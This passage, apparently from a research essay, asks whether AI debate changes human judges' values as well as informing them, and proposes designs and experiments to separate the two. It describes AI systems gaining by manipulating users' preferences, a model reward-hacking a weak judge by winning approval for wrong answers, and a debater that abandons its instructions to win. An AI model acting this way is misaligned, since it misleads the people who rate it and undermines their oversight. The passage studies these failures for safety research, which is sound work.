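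In the first experiment, with 124 people, the rule-based chatbot raised D and left U about the same, while the outcome-based chatbot did the reverse. Afterward, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on D and 0.98 on U. (Psychologists write this measure as d, and conventionally call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.) Two weeks later, when participants answered the dilemmas again on their own, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

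A second experiment, with 274 people, tested whether the effect extended to questions the chatbots had not discussed. After the dilemmas, participants rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, gun restrictions and the death penalty. The rule-based chatbot strengthened D, which made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies. The outcome-based chatbot strengthened U, but this had no consistent effect on people's views of the policies. Lyu and colleagues explain that people who mainly want to avoid doing wrong are wary of any change, while people who care about outcomes can still disagree about what the outcomes will be.

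This is the best evidence so far that talking to an AI system can change people's priorities and not just their opinion of a case. Oddly, though, support fell for every policy, whether liberals or conservatives usually favour it. The rule-based chatbot had spent 20 dilemmas giving reasons not to do things, and people may have got into the habit of saying no. Lyu and colleagues also measured views on the policies straight after the conversations, so we don't know whether that part of the effect lasted.

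The chatbots in both experiments argued for one side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested chatbots that were meant to be neutral. Its 200 American participants advised people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner wants to stay. Three-quarters of them first talked a dilemma through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed to act as a "thinking partner", make no recommendation and advocate no values. The others read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about their general values before the conversation or summary, straight after it, and again after another dilemma with no AI help.

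Participants rated how much they resembled people with various goals. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each participant's average rating from their answers, so that the scores reflected the relative importance of each value and not a tendency to give high ratings. After the conversation, participants gave more priority to personal goals, especially achievement and power, relative to social ones than people who had read the summary did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (d = 0.37 to 0.51). It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, later in the same short session.

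The shift faded within the hour and probably did the participants no harm. But a debate judge votes as soon as the debate ends, when such a shift would be strongest. A developer who trained a system on thousands of these votes could give it a priority that none of the judges still held by that evening. It is unclear whether the effect is large enough to change many votes, because Rahman and colleagues did not score which way the participants' advice leaned.

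### Facts in political persuasion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that much of its effect comes from facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular position. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, was less persuasive than the basic instruction. Across all the versions they tested, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

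Hackenburg and colleagues counted the models' claims but did not measure what participants learned, and many of the claims were wrong, so we can't conclude that these conversations informed people. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In a debate, an opponent could challenge false claims, which is one reason to expect debate to inform judges better than a single persuader would.

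The failure of moral reframing doesn't show that people's values are hard to change either, since a speaker who reframes an issue appeals to values the listener already holds. Learning a fact can also change what people care about as well as what they believe.

Persuasion also depends on trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the other party made it less persuasive, even though it was instructed to remain truthful. That is compatible with facts being what persuades people, because it is reasonable to discount claims from a source you think is biased. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), however, providing information changed attitudes but not behaviour, and the strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got people to act. If a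 similar gap exists for moral questions, developers may learn little from a judge's vote about what the judge would do.

The table compares these results with the experiments on moral judgements and values.

| Study | The AI system's part | Effect straight after | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Argued for stricter or more lenient ratings | +1.25 or −0.50 on a nine-point scale | +1.48 or −0.67 after two weeks |
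| Lyu and colleagues | Argued from rules or from outcomes | d = 0.90 (D) and 0.98 (U) | d = 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues (2026) | Helped people think, without taking a side | d = 0.37 to 0.51 | Near zero by the next task |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued for a political position | 8.3 points out of 100 with the basic instruction | 36–42% of the effect after a month, in conversations with GPT-4o |

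The effects lasted when the AI system was pushing in one direction and faded when it wasn't. In a debate, two systems push in opposite directions, so their influence on the judge's values might cancel out, or the better speaker might win. We can't tell which from these experiments.

### What people learn in a weekend of deliberation

Political scientists have been asking for much longer whether people change their minds because they learn something. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, spends a few days in discussion with one another and with experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, describe the goal as finding people's "full-consideration" attitudes, the ones they would have with unlimited information and reflection. Irving and Askell had nearly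 the same idealized judge in mind for AI alignment.

The first Deliberative Poll brought 301 people to Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell report that average answers changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale, and support for the right to remain silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. Participants also learned a good deal. For example, the share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose by more than 30 percentage points.

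An average can stay nearly the same even when many people change their answers. Support for the death penalty was 3.80 before the weekend and 3.79 after it, but only 58% of participants gave the same answer both times. A developer who checked only whether debates changed the average verdict could miss changes like these.

Researchers disagree about how much of the opinion change in deliberation comes from learning. Luskin and Fishkin's *Deliberation and Learning* reports that across a series of Deliberative Polls, the people who knew the most at the end often accounted for a disproportionate share of the change. For *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) recorded who said what to whom at one national event. He found that well-justified arguments between participants consistently predicted changes of opinion, and he attributes these changes more to persuasion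 between individuals than to gains in knowledge. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) also connects changes of opinion to participants selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments.

These findings may conflict less than they appear. The Manchester knowledge quiz had eight questions, and half were about British politics in general, such as the number of members of parliament. Participants could learn from each other's arguments that short prison sentences often make people lose their jobs, and the quiz wouldn't measure it. On the other hand, people who score well at the end may simply have been paying attention, and so have been more open to persuasion of every kind.

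The Manchester poll is even less informative about values. Luskin and colleagues asked about the values that might underlie people's policy views, but only once, before the event, because they expected the answers to change little. The poll also had no control group. Participants became less punitive and knew more about prisons, but we don't know whether they also came to care more about prisoners.

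Later polls have added control groups, but the causes of any changes are still hard to identify. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects*, by Siu, Bradburn and colleagues, followed more than 500 American voters who had spent a weekend deliberating. A year later they differed from a control group in how they voted. The paper attributes this to greater political engagement, which is neither a new fact nor a new value. The cause matters to supporters of deliberation because, as *Change for the Better* points out, we have no grounds for calling people's new opinions better unless deliberation changed them in the way that theories of deliberation say it should. On the evidential reading, the same holds for debate.

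### Why facts and values are hard to separate

In Manchester, experts who defended the rights of suspects had asked participants to imagine being wrongly accused, which many participants may seldom have done. Luskin and colleagues suspect that this changed how people thought about the issue as well as what they knew, and they offer this as one explanation of the results.

Suppose a participant imagines a night in a police cell for a crime she didn't commit, and then supports the right to silence. She may have learned how frightening it would be, and she may also have come to care more about people it happens to. As with the helmet vote, either change could have the same effect on her answer.

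Asking judges about other cases may not show whether a debate informed them or changed what they value, because new facts can carry over to other questions just as new priorities can. Lyu and colleagues' result with the 11 policies is impressive because a new priority should affect more than the question that produced it. But Carro and colleagues designed their related questions on the assumption that a judge who learns one thing about supersonic aircraft will reason better about another. If the woman who imagined the cell also becomes more sympathetic to psychiatric patients held against their will, she may have new values, or she may have understood what it is like to be locked up.

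Another approach is to state the facts and ask people to accept them. Lyu and colleagues did this with dilemmas that state what each harmful act will achieve, but they acknowledge that people don't always believe it. The person with a U of 0.4 rejects harm in five of the ten cases where it would do more good than bad. Suppose she rejects it in two of those cases because she doubts that it would really save anyone. If a chatbot convinces her that it would, she will change those two answers, and her U will rise to 0.6. By this measure she has become more utilitarian, although she cares about outcomes exactly as much as before.

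Questions about general values avoid this problem because they don't describe a case, but people may answer them according to whatever is on their minds. Someone who has just spent ten minutes discussing a promotion may rate achievement highly because she has been thinking about it. That could explain why the shift Rahman and colleagues found in 2026 disappeared so quickly.

### An experiment that would settle more

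A better experiment would measure facts and priorities separately, and measure priorities on cases that nobody had debated. It could use the question about bicycle helmets and assign people at random to three groups:

- The *debate group* hears two AI systems argue about a helmet law and votes on it.
- The *facts group* reads a list of the factual claims from those debates, after experts have checked them, and votes on the same law.
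- The *control group* hears a debate about a scientific question and also votes on the helmet law.

Everyone would answer the same kinds of question before, straight after and a month later. Some questions would ask for factual estimates, such as how many serious injuries a helmet law would prevent. Others would be about rules that never came up, such as compulsory life jackets on hired boats, and would state how many injuries each rule would prevent. Participants would also say how many injuries they thought each rule would really prevent, so that researchers could spot anyone who didn't believe the stated figure. As in Rahman and colleagues' study of values, the cases would change each time but remain equivalent, so that people couldn't just repeat their earlier answers.

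Researchers could vary the number of injuries a rule prevents to find the point at which each person starts to support it. They wouldn't need to measure the loss of autonomy in the same units. If someone used to require a rule to prevent at least 30 injuries a year and now requires only 20, her priorities seem to have changed. In the helmet model, she supports a rule when benefit divided by loss is greater than (1 − w)/w, so an increase in her w from 0.4 to 0.5 would lower her threshold from 30 to 20.

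| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Factual estimates change, but switching points don't | The debate informed people and left their priorities alone. |
| Switching points change in the debate group only | Something in the debate besides the checked facts changed people's priorities. |
| Switching points change as much in the facts group | Learning the facts was enough to change people's priorities. |
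| Switching points change, then return within a month | The votes recorded priorities that people held only briefly. |

The experiment would have to be large. By a common rule of thumb, a study needs about 16/d² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. An effect of 0.4, similar to the one on stated values, would take 100 people per group. If only 40% of that effect remained after a month, as with the political opinions that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, d would be 0.16 and each group would need 625 people. Lyu and colleagues lost about a fifth of their participants between the first and last sessions, so starting with about 800 per group would be sensible.

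Some of the undebated cases should be about rules with benefits other than safety, such as quieter streets. If the debate made people care less about autonomy in general, they would accept those rules more readily too, but not if it only taught them how bad head injuries are. However, someone who minds injuries more because she now understands what they are like will give the same answers as someone who has simply come to mind them more. Giving half of the facts group a first-person account of living with a brain injury would show whether such accounts move people's switching points further than figures do. It wouldn't show whether the people who moved had learned something or changed their values, and developers would still have to decide whether they want judges to hear such accounts.

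## Whether debate can be set up to speak for people who have not heard it

Until somebody runs an experiment like that, developers won't know how often debates change what judges care about. But they can prepare for the possibility by changing how they use the verdict. The replies to the conditional fallacy suggest four designs:

- Ask the judge to vote by the priorities they had before the debate.
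- Let people who haven't heard the debate decide whether to accept a change in the judge's priorities.
- Have the debaters argue only about facts, and leave the weighing to unaided people.
- Compare the verdict with that of an unaided group, and hold back when they differ.

To choose between them, developers have to decide whose preferences count when a person's preferences change.

### Which of a person's preferences should count

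Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this question an early formal treatment. In the usual model of AI training, one fixed reward function scores everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues instead write the reward as

*R_θ(s, a, s′),*

which is how a person in cognitive state θ rates the system's taking action a in situation s and bringing about situation s′. The state θ includes the person's beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences, and the system's actions can change it.

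In the paper's main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but if an AI system showed him some, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Each exposure is worth −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. A system that tries to maximize Bob's total satisfaction, judged by his preferences at each step, can score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it has an incentive to convert him. If only his final opinion counts, a single exposure is enough to create that incentive.

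Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose the preferences and find a problem with each.

| Whose preferences score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at that moment | The system gains by making people easier to please. |
| The person's at the end | Whatever they wanted before the change counts for nothing. |
| The person's at the start | The system may lock people into their present views. |
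| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on them. |
| The person's at that moment, if the system leaves their development alone | There may be little the system can do. |
| The person's at that moment, looking one step ahead | Quick influence can still pay, and the system is less capable. |
| A privileged set | Somebody has to choose it. |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies. |

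An ordinary debate verdict is closest to the second row, because the judge votes after the arguments have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues also put the standard method of training language models on human ratings in that row.

They also argue that the formal structure may not be enough to determine which influence is good. Suppose the system gave Bob piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved. The numbers could be the same, but most of us would feel differently about the result. So developers have to judge which changes are legitimate.

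Later work has mostly tried to say more about those judgements. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which of a person's changing moral judgements a system should follow, and suggests giving more weight to changes that come from proper deliberation and treating random variation as noise. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that alignment should govern how AI systems shape preferences, so that people's values stay coherent and well informed as they develop, are protected against manipulation, and change in ways people endorse on reflection. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a whole population, whose values may drift while the system's target stays fixed.

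### Asking the judge to vote by their old priorities

The third row of the table would protect the judge's original priorities, but it would also restore their factual mistakes, since θ includes both. Smith's advice model suggests keeping the new facts and going back only to the old priorities. After the debate, the developers would ask the judge what to do *given what you cared about beforehand*. In the helmet example, the score becomes

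*score = w before × benefit after − (1 − w before) × loss of autonomy after.*

If the debate corrects the benefit to 0.8, the score is still +0.08, and the judge votes for the law. If a moving speech raises the judge's w to 0.5 without teaching the judge anything, the score stays at −0.04, and the judge votes against it. Both votes are right if the verdict is meant to represent people whose w is 0.4. The debaters would also gain nothing by changing the judge's priorities, as long as the judge followed the instruction.

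The person who has to report the old priorities no longer has them, and may misremember them. Wolfe and Williams (2018, *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*) studied a similar task. They first asked people how effective spanking is as discipline. In a later session, the same people read a one-sided text about it, gave their current beliefs and tried to recall their original ones. Their recollections were biased towards their current beliefs. This bias was unrelated to how well they had understood the text, so choosing careful readers as judges might not help.

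Wolfe and Williams studied memory for beliefs, and memory for priorities may be better or worse. But even a small error can change the judge's vote in the helmet example. If she remembers her old w as 0.46 instead of 0.4, the score is +0.01 and she votes for the law, although she has sincerely tried to follow the instruction. She may not suspect that she has anything to correct, just as the participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment didn't realize that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

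Developers could avoid relying on memory by measuring each judge's priorities before the debate, using switching-point questions like those in the last section. After the debate, they would ask the judge only for factual estimates and calculate the vote themselves. They could also train a model on unaided people's answers to cases with the facts supplied, and use it in place of the judge's earlier self. Developers can keep a copy of this model from before the debate, so this method doesn't rely on memory either. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also uses a saved copy, in its case of one debater, which resets after every question and serves a different purpose.

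Neither method works well when the debate raises something the judge had never considered. The judge who came to care more about chickens may have had no view before the debate about how much their suffering matters compared with cheap food. If we recorded a weight of zero, we would be treating the lack of a view as a decision that their suffering doesn't matter. We could ask what the judge would have said if someone had raised the subject earlier, but the answer depends on how they raised it.

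### Asking people whether they accept the change

Developers could ask whether the people debate is supposed to represent would accept a change in the judge's priorities, instead of cancelling every such change. This applies Rosati's test to debate. Judges could say in advance which kinds of change they would want their votes to reflect. Alternatively, after the debate, developers could describe the change to people whose priorities resemble the judge's original priorities and ask whether they would trust her new view.

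This design improves on the previous one by letting people approve of moral growth. Someone who has never thought about chickens may be happy to defer to a version of herself who has seen accurate footage of a farm, but not to one who has heard a brilliant speech. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly express preferences about which changes to one's own preferences are welcome, so developers would have to collect them separately.

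People's answers may depend on how the question is worded. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which people's preferences varied with wording, such as whether doctors described a treatment by its survival rate or its death rate. An increase in w can be described as "the judge came to care more about preventing injuries" or as "the judge came to care less about freedom", and people may well accept the change under one description and reject it under the other.

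The landlord from the section on idealizing less, who would reject any change that made him sympathetic to the minority families, poses a more serious problem. Asking a panel of similar landlords would make the refusal more certain, since voting doesn't remove a prejudice that most voters share. If developers then trained a system on the changes that landlords accept, and other landlords relied on its advice, the prejudice could become harder to change, which is the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues warn about.

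Developers could limit the veto with a test that Irving and Askell suggest in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They describe an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, putting white-sounding names on some and African American-sounding names on others. The names affected how often employers responded. Most people would agree that an applicant's name shouldn't affect whether they get called back, so researchers can check whether debate reduces this bias without knowing which applicants an employer ought to call back.

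A developer could give the landlord two applications that differ only in the family's name. If a debate makes him treat the two alike, the developer keeps that change whether or not his earlier self would accept it. This seems a good rule for moral questions, but it works by overruling the people the verdict was supposed to represent. It also helps only with features that nearly everyone agrees are irrelevant. It doesn't help decide whether a judge should give the same weight to chickens as to dogs, which is the kind of question people would want a debate about.

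### Measuring how far a debate pulled the judge

A developer who didn't want to let the earlier self decide could try to measure how far the debate moved the judge from ideal deliberation. Two AI researchers considered a version of this idea in an online exchange about defending people against AI-written persuasion.

One of them suggested that detecting manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. If an attacker's AI can work out that a message will lead you into error, an equally capable AI on your side can work that out too and warn you. The other asked how your AI would calculate the departure from ideal deliberation when nobody has defined it. Your AI can explain why a factual claim is false, but it may be no better than you are at finding the error in a message that looks like an ordinary philosophical argument. Filtering out whatever a normal speaker would be unlikely to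 say is not a solution, because it could block real moral progress.

The first researcher answered that a defender could look for selection. Suppose the attacker generates several plausible messages and always sends the one that moves you furthest towards its conclusion. Any one message could be harmless, but over a conversation the messages lean in one direction more than chance would explain. He conceded that a defender who sees only the messages that were sent can't easily distinguish this from a conversation that leans one way because the arguments favour that side.

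Some invented numbers show how strong the effect could be. Suppose the statements a debater might plausibly make about helmets would change the judge's w by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the debater picks statements at random, w stays around 0.4. If it picks whichever of ten statements raises w most each time, each pick adds about 0.03, and after four picks w is about 0.52, even if none of the statements is false or unusual.

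Developers of AI debate are in a better position than the defender in that exchange, because they control the debaters. They can generate statements that a debater could have made but didn't, show them to other judges, and find out how much of the change in judges' views comes from selection. But they still won't know whether the selection was bad, because the most effective of ten statements may also be the best argument.

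*DeliberationBench* (2026) replaces ideal deliberation with something researchers can observe. It measures how people's views on policies change after they talk to language models, and compares this with how views on the same policies changed in deliberative polls. A control group talks to a chatbot about travel. A similar test for debate would check whether AI debates move judges in the same direction as a weekend of balanced discussion does. A large difference would be a good reason to investigate, but similar results would be only partly reassuring, because researchers still disagree about why people change their minds in deliberative polls.

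### Debating only the facts

If it is hard to say which changes in priorities are acceptable, developers could try to keep priorities out of the debate. Two AI systems would argue about how many injuries a helmet law would prevent and how many people would stop cycling because of it. One group of judges would settle these questions, and a different group, who hadn't heard the debate, would use the estimates to decide whether the law was worth having.

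This uses debate where the evidence for it is best. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems with checkable answers. A strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The paper compared this with letting the strong model argue for its answer unopposed. The judge's score averaged how well it recognised right answers and how well it recognised wrong ones. Debate raised that score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Most of the gain came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers.

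Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than repeating them. With five pairs, this is a plausible pattern more than an established rule, but it suggests why facts are a better subject for debate than priorities. Developers can test whether a critic is better than the judge at estimating injuries, but to test whether it is better at deciding how much freedom is worth, they would already need a standard for that.

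Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique did as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals. If that holds for factual questions about policy, developers can shorten the debate, which gives the debaters less opportunity to influence anything else.

But separating facts from priorities is hard. Debaters can still change what the factual judges care about, and a judge who has become more worried about injuries may predict more of them. Deciding whether a mild concussion counts as a "serious injury" is also partly a value judgement. And the people who do the weighing need a summary they can understand. Two or three numbers might be enough for the helmet law, but a city's transit system could involve thousands of relevant facts, and whoever chooses the few to report has already done much of the weighing.

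The design also leaves people's priorities as they are, including the prejudiced ones. This is what we want if the verdict is meant to represent those people, but using it to settle what is right commits Southwood's concessional fallacy.

### Holding back when the verdicts differ

In the remaining design, debates can cover anything, but the system doesn't always act on the result. Developers would put the same question to judges who had heard a debate and to a group who hadn't. If the two groups agreed, the system would learn the shared answer. Otherwise, it would learn to explain the disagreement or leave the decision to people.

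Irving and Askell make a case for this, which they call a hopeful note. They count a system as aligned, even where people still disagree, if it recognises what it doesn't know and chooses actions that will work out either way. This is sometimes impossible, as when a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right at once. But they think there is usually a safe fallback for long-term safety, which is to wait and deliberate further. That may not be the best choice, but it leaves us no worse off than if we had no powerful AI system.

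The strictest of Carroll and colleagues' eight proposals, in the last row of the table, works in a similar way. It permits an action only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as good as inaction, so the system may do less when debaters can change people in more ways. Suppose the helmet judge could end up with a w of 0.4 or 0.5. If the benefit is 0.8, the law scores +0.08 and +0.20, so the system may recommend it. If the benefit is 0.5, the law scores −0.04 and +0.05, so the system may not recommend it. If some debate could also lower her w to 0.2, the law would score −0.16 at that w even with a benefit of 0.8, so the system could not recommend it in that case either.

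Comparing the judges with one actual group avoids this, because the group's priorities are fixed. But if the group doesn't know the relevant facts, it will disagree with the judges whenever the debate has corrected a mistake, and the system will hold back in exactly the cases where debate was useful. So the group should receive a checked list of the facts from the debate, which brings back some of the difficulties of the previous design.

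In the earlier example of a city with 100 policies, a group with the judge's original w and the same facts would disagree with her on 20. The system would answer the other 80 and leave those 20 to people, which seems acceptable. The table shows how the designs would treat three of the possible debates about helmets if everything works as intended.

| What the debate does | Ordinary vote | Old priorities | Accepted changes only | Facts only | Comparison with an informed group |
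|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the benefit to 0.8 | For | For | For | For | For |
| Raises w to 0.5 | For | Against | For, if people accept the new w | Against | Hold back |
| Raises w to 0.43 and the benefit to 0.55 | For | Against | For, if people accept the new w | Against | Hold back |

Holding back can also do harm. Cyclists keep having accidents while the city deliberates. If the landlords' group and the informed judges disagree about the minority families, doing nothing leaves the families with nowhere to live. Carroll and colleagues admit that it can be hard even to define inaction. If a user asks an AI system whether to support a curfew and it refuses to answer, the user may conclude that both sides have equally good arguments.

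Two random groups will rarely vote identically, so developers would also have to decide how much disagreement should make the system hold back. One suggestion in the discussion of UK AISI's post, made about a different safety setting, is to tighten the setting until the system stops making progress on useful work, and then relax it a little. This is practical, but the limit would then depend on how much usefulness developers are willing to lose rather than on how much the debates have changed people.

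To save money, developers would probably use models to predict both groups. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that models with shared weights and training data may make mistakes that are more alike than people's. Two such predictors could agree because they share an error, and the system would then give a confident answer when it should abstain.

### What happens when developers train on debates

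These designs are proposals about votes, and training can undo a proposal that looks sound on paper. The most informative training experiment so far is by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind. (RLAIF means training a model on ratings from another AI system.) In August 2026 they reported what happened when they trained a model through debate on hard mathematics problems:

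1. The model, playing Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, playing Bob, writes a short critique of it.
3. A weaker model votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

They never trained the judge, and they used the correct answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one model on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and another directly on the correct answers.

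| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict after a debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45% of it. Without a critic, the model learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell after the peak. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2.1-point gain, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

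This result is encouraging for debate, but Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques to get it. In early trials, Bob's critiques became very long and he won almost every time, whether or not Alice was right. They fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. However, a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. On a moral question, a short limit might leave no room for the explanation a judge needs to tell a good reason from an appealing slogan.

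Another result bears on the design that relies on old priorities. In one version, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. He did so at first, but because he earned more by winning, he learned to attack nearly everything, just as he did when instructed to argue against Alice. Telling debaters to leave the judge's priorities alone would probably fail in the same way if they could win by changing those priorities, so developers have to change how they count the votes instead.

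Extra rounds also had a different effect here than they did for Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their debaters. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, letting Alice reply to Bob made the verdicts more reliable, but a reply made no difference with the normal judge. So whether a shorter debate is safe may depend on how well the judge can check claims alone.

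Kenton and colleagues caution that tasks involving value judgements "may behave differently", because without an objective answer a judge may find it much harder to distinguish sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments. Human judges also carry the effects of one debate into the next, whereas the judge in their study was never updated and so began every debate in the same state.

### Comparing trained models

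To find out whether any of the four designs works, developers would need to train models with it and compare them on questions that nobody had debated. They could start with copies of one model, training one on ordinary votes after debates, one on the votes of unaided people, and one with each design.

The developers would then find each model's switching point, measured here as a ratio of benefit to loss. Suppose the users have a w of 0.4, so their switching point is 1.5. If debates raise the judges' w to 0.5, the model trained on ordinary votes should switch at about 1.0. A design represents the users if its model both switches at about 1.5 and estimates benefits as accurately as the model trained on ordinary votes. Without the second condition, the model trained on unaided votes would pass, even though it gained no accuracy from the debates.

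Developers could also test a design without measuring the users' priorities. They could train two copies with the same design and the same facts, but let the debaters give moving speeches about safety in one set of debates and about freedom in the other. If the speeches raise the judges' w to 0.5 in one set and lower it to 0.3 in the other, ordinary votes would produce one model that switches at 1.0 and another at about 2.3. A design that keeps such speeches from affecting the system should produce two models that switch at nearly the same point. Developers should repeat the comparison throughout training, because debaters may take a long time to discover that they can win by changing what judges care about.

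A model could pass both tests and still be prejudiced. If developers trained it to represent the landlords, it should reproduce their switching points, including the higher standard they set for families from the minority. Giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the family's name would reveal this prejudice, and a model that represents the landlords more faithfully will do worse on this test.
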